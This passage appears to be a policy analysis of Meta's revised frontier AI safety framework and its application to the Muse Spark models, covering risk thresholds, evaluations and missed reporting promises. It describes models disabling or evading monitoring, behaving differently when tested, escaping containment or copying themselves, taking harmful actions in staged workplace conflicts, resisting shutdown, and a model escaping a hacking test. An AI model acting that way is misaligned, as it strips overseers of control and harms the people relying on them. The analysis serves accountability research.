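| Risks covered | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| High risk | The model gives significant uplift | Releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
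| What Meta does at high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Developing the model further could "substantially contribute" to one, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and safeguards cannot prevent this |
| What Meta does at critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
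| What Meta publishes | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release, and a model spec |
| Next review | No deadline | Within 12 months |
| Seoul commitments | Cited in the first sentence | Not mentioned |

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as to be "a material factor in a given outcome". This largely answers the complaint that two equally dangerous models could each avoid the critical rating because neither was unique. The old uniqueness test remains only in the second half of the critical threshold, and Meta removed the line that required the scenario to be impossible without "this particular model".

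Version 2 also partly addresses the problem of risk rising gradually from one release to the next. The first framework covered only disasters that nobody could bring about with existing tools, a baseline that rises every time someone releases a better model. Meta now asks what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's new model should no longer make Meta's look safer. The change is incomplete, because the glossary still describes uplift studies in which the control group can use "existing AI models".

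The new section on loss of control covers two failures. In one, Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before releasing it, perhaps because AI speeds up research so much that Meta's testing can't keep up, or because models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the other, Meta can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitoring or learns to evade it. Meta lists the risk of models escaping containment or copying themselves as a subject for further research, so the framework has no working threshold for it yet.

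Meta also published some numbers, though it had said in its first framework that the science could not yet support such numbers. Two of them are illustrative limits that outsiders can compare with the Muse Spark results.

| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER (dangerous biology requests) | Refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time | 98.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (harmful actions in staged workplace conflicts) | Act harmfully at most 50% of the time | 47.7% |

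Muse Spark passed the first easily and the second narrowly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0% on Agentic Misalignment, so a limit of 50% is very lenient. Meta published the framework a day before the launch, so it probably knew Muse Spark's score when it chose the limit. The limit applies only once a model has passed certain capability tests, which Muse Spark may not have done, and Muse Spark 1.1 later did much better. Still, the limit is weak evidence of restraint if Meta set it after seeing the score.

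### Does Meta still promise to stop?

In the opening section of its first framework, Meta promised that if a model reached critical risk and safeguards could not fix it, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In version 2, Meta kept the measures in the matching sentence but removed the words about stopping. According to the change log, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations".

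Meta still has a duty to halt, though it is now implied by the conditions for continuing. The new table allows Meta to continue developing a critical-risk model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". Under the more precise text below the table, Meta may continue only once it has completed its risk assessments and put in place safeguards that it has shown to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

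In some ways the new rule is stricter. More models can reach the critical level, because that level now covers dangers that arise during development. Meta must now have built and validated adequate safeguards before it resumes work, whereas the first framework required only that it had "identified" them. Meta also removed the procedure that let it add a new scenario to the framework and then move a critical model down to high risk.

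In other ways the rule is weaker. "Acceptable levels" is vague, and a reader has to rely on the later paragraph to give it meaning. Under the first framework, staff also had to pause while they investigated. Suppose a model is found, halfway through training, to be able to switch off its monitoring software. The first framework had no rule for that danger, but it required an immediate pause for a comparable weapons risk. Under version 2, staff have to infer the pause from the assessment being unfinished. An explicit instruction would be more reliable when a training run is very expensive and a competitor is about to launch.

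Meta's Seoul commitments still apply even though it removed the reference to Seoul. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they are open about it and give reasons. Meta's change log lists the changes clearly but gives no reasons for them, and it has no entry for version 1.1. Meta says future updates will include "a justification for the modification". By that standard, it should have explained why it dropped the word "stop".

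The timing makes the missing explanation more awkward. Muse Spark was the first model that Meta publicly rated as high-risk, and Meta had said in its first framework that it would not release such models externally. That framework also allowed safeguards to lower a model's rating, so Meta could have defended the launch under the old rules too. A new generation of models is also a natural occasion to update a policy. There is no evidence that Meta rewrote the framework to allow Muse Spark's release, but the suspicion would be much easier to dismiss if Meta had published the new rules weeks earlier and given its reasons.

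### Ratings and reports for the Muse models

Meta rates each model twice, first without safeguards and then for the residual risk once safeguards are in place.

| Model and release date (2026) | Type of release | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Closed, in the Meta AI assistant | High for chemical and biological risks | Moderate or lower | 28 April, 20 days later |
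| Muse Spark Contemplating, gradually from April | Closed, in a chat window | High for chemical and biological risks | Moderate or lower | 3 June, up to eight weeks later |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | Closed, in Meta AI and through an API | High for chemical and biological risks; not ruled out for hacking | Moderate or lower | 9 July, the same day |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Closed, through an API | High not ruled out for chemical and biological risks | Moderate or lower | Model card at launch; full report apparently still to come |

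This is a big improvement on Llama 4, because anyone can now see how dangerous Meta thought each of these models was and dispute its assessment.

Meta has been less consistent about when it publishes. Its report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the 8 April launch. That probably satisfies Version 2's promise of a report "in a timely manner", but it does not fit another passage, which describes the report as "published alongside" the release. However, in its launch post, dated 8 April, Meta told readers that full results "are available in our Safety & Preparedness Report", and in another post with the same date it listed the report among the things it was detailing "today". Meta may have edited the posts afterwards, or it may have put out an earlier version of the report at launch.

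The delay for Contemplating depends on when people first got access. Meta announced the mode on 8 April and said it "will be rolling out gradually", while the June report describes the release as a decision that follows from its findings. Meta was on time if only a small test group had access before June. But if many users did, they had a more capable model for weeks before the public could read about its risks.

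The delay for Muse Wonder is more serious because it is Meta's most capable model. By early December, almost eight weeks after launch, the full preparedness report still seemed to be missing. Pogorelec reports that the model card gives risk ratings, but a preparedness report should also explain the decision to release the model and show the results behind that decision.

It is unclear whether Meta published reports on Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. It may not have had to, because version 2 of its framework requires a new report only when a release adds a lot of computing power, crosses a risk threshold or becomes materially more capable in a dangerous area. But if Muse Spark 1.3 is as good at coding as Wang said, it probably meets the last condition, because models that are better at coding tend to be better at hacking.

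### How Muse Spark 1.1 went from high risk to release

Because outside developers could connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, Meta assessed all uses of the model as if they came through the API, the riskiest route.

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta started from the original Muse Spark's high rating. Version 1.1 did better on some tests, rising from 39.2 to 55.2 out of 100 on using biological design software and from 54.1 to 63.2 on getting genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. Meta kept the high rating and concluded that the model added no new kind of danger.

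The framework requires hacking tests in stages. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each, has to take harder tests before Meta can release it. The original Muse Spark had already reached that threshold. It did not complete any scenario in a test of attacks across whole networks, and Meta rated its hacking risk moderate.

Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97.0% of the simple challenges within ten attempts. In the harder tests, it reproduced 59.0% of 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, up from 43.5%. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding with 5 of 869 within two hours and 7 within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 216 within two hours. But the framework lists a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software as an example of high risk, and even a handful of successes comes close to that. Meta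 said it could not rule out high risk and adopted the rating "conservatively". A cautious company should apply such a rule this way, particularly when its model is well behind the best.

Meta then had to show that safeguards reduced both risks to moderate or lower. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters, and monitored users for persistent misuse. With these in place, the model refused 96.8% of the dangerous biology requests even when testers used a standard set of tricks. On one test of hacking requests, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% against GPT-5.5 and 42.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. The tradeoff was that the model wrongly refused 5.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5.

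These results support Meta's decision, but they leave some gaps:

- The tricks in the biology test were a fixed set. A determined attacker would adapt to each refusal, as the attackers did in some of Meta's hacking tests.
- Version 2 has a numerical standard for refusing biology requests but none for hacking requests, so the second judgement has no stated pass mark.
- In April, Meta postponed a full assessment of one outcome, the development of new biological weapons by skilled people, until a later deployment made it necessary. It explained that Muse Spark had no API. Muse Spark 1.1 had one, and Meta ran a relevant test, but its July summary gives a finding only for the other two weapons outcomes.

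The explanation about the API was slightly inaccurate, because Meta's April launch post had also announced a private API preview for selected users. A small group of vetted users poses much less risk than the public, but the assessment should have covered them too.

Meta made the final judgement itself. Under version 2, the chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the pre-safeguards rating, and either may approve a release, though another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval. The April report identified these two officers, by title, as the key decision-makers for Muse Spark. The same two people presumably decided on version 1.1, but the July report does not identify who did, although Meta had promised that its reports would "detail our internal governance processes".

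This is better than the anonymous leadership team of 2025, because the public knows whom to hold responsible, but it gives little independence. The chief AI officer, Wang, runs the division that builds the models, and the Director reports to him. Meta's internal governance staff review the process from time to time and its board has general oversight, but version 2 gives neither a veto over a particular model. Outside consultants helped Meta interpret its biology results, but Meta did not need their approval for its conclusion.

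The model's escape from a hacking test became public about four weeks after the release. Osmonbekov reports that Irregular, the outside company running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". The incident is consistent with the rating before safeguards, which already allowed for dangerous hacking skills, but it suggests that Meta should finish its work on containment, since it named that risk in April but set no threshold for it.

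### Opening a model from a high-risk line

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Version 2 of the framework has several demanding rules for such a release.

Meta promises to train a model further in the dangerous subjects before an open release, to find out how capable an attacker could make it. It also promises to assume that attackers can retrain the model, and to update the preparedness report when a closed model becomes an open one. The model still has to end up at moderate risk or lower.

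Muse Spark 1.2 seems unlikely to meet that last condition. Meta rated both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 as high-risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards. Under Version 2, a minor update by default inherits the rating of the model it builds on, and a major update that makes a model more capable in those areas needs a new report. Either way, 1.2 starts out as high-risk unless Meta has shown otherwise. The safeguards that brought the earlier models down to moderate were mostly refusals, filters and monitoring, which an attacker with the weights can remove or avoid.

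Meta has a few possible answers. It might have removed dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that is harder to reverse. It did some of this for the original Muse Spark, but that model still reached the high threshold. It might have tested 1.2 more thoroughly and found that the earlier ratings were too cautious. This is plausible, since Meta gave those ratings partly because it could not rule out a danger. Or it might argue that attackers could already download models that are nearly as good, as some of its April tests suggested. That argument fits the first framework better than the second, which measures risk against a world without general-purpose AI.

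Any of these answers would belong in an updated report. It is unclear whether Meta has published one, so outsiders cannot verify whether it complied for the release where the framework matters most. If Meta opened the model without the extra training and the updated assessment, it broke its own rules.

Muse Glimmer raises the same question on a smaller scale. Meta distilled it from Muse, training the small model to imitate the larger one, and released it on 10 August under a permissive licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). With 30 billion parameters, Glimmer is probably too weak to count as frontier AI under version 2, in which case Meta did not have to produce a preparedness report for it. But the definition depends partly on how capable a model is in the dangerous areas, and distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability, so Meta would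 have needed to run at least a few tests to be sure.

### Has the framework held anything back?

Meta released every model whose rating is described above, but it publishes reports only on models that it releases. If it had rejected a model as too dangerous, the public might never have heard, which makes the releases weaker evidence against the framework. Llama 4 Behemoth apparently never came out, but it is not a good example of such a rejection. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to make it good enough.

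Zuckerberg also reportedly said in September 2026 that Meta delayed Muse, its personal agent, for safety reasons. This would be useful evidence that safety work can change Meta's schedule, but it is unclear where he said it, how long the delay was or which problem caused it. In Koebler's reporting on the launch, however, a Meta employee described protections that the company added hurriedly to avoid a delay. Both accounts could be true if Meta postponed the launch once and was reluctant to do so again.

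Even a confirmed delay would not show that the framework had worked. Muse is a product, and the problems Koebler described were security flaws in the system around the model. Meta has a separate risk review for new products, and that review could have caused a delay without anyone consulting the thresholds for catastrophic risk.

### Promises that remain open

Version 2 contains more promises that outsiders can check than the first framework did. By early December 2026, eight months after publishing Version 2, Meta had a mixed record of following it.

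| Promise in version 2 | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risk ratings with reasons | Kept for the Muse Spark models | Three reports explain the ratings; Muse Wonder has ratings in its model card |
| Publish a report with each frontier release | Partly kept | Muse Spark 1.1's was on time, Muse Spark's came 20 days after launch, and Muse Wonder's full report seems to be missing |
| Publish a model spec | Apparently not kept yet | Meta has tested models against an internal specification |
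| Update a report after a major incident | Unclear | Meta promised a retrospective on the August incident |
| Update a report when a closed model becomes open | Unclear | The rule applies to Muse Spark Open |
| Set up further channels for staff to report breaches | Unverifiable | Meta said in April that it was developing them |
| Review the framework within 12 months | Not yet due | The deadline is April 2027 |

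A model spec is a public description of how a company wants its models to behave. Meta's is supposed to cover honesty, when to refuse, and whether a model should accept being shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published one. Meta set no deadline, so it has not strictly broken the promise. But it evidently has something to publish, because it tested Muse Spark against what it called "an internal behavior specification" and measured how well Muse Spark 1.1 followed a set of behavioural principles.

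Without the full document, outsiders can see how a model scored but not always what Meta was aiming for. If Muse Spark resists shutdown in a test, for example, a published spec would show whether Meta considers that a defect. This matters more for an agent that acts on someone's behalf than for a chatbot, and Meta now offers both.
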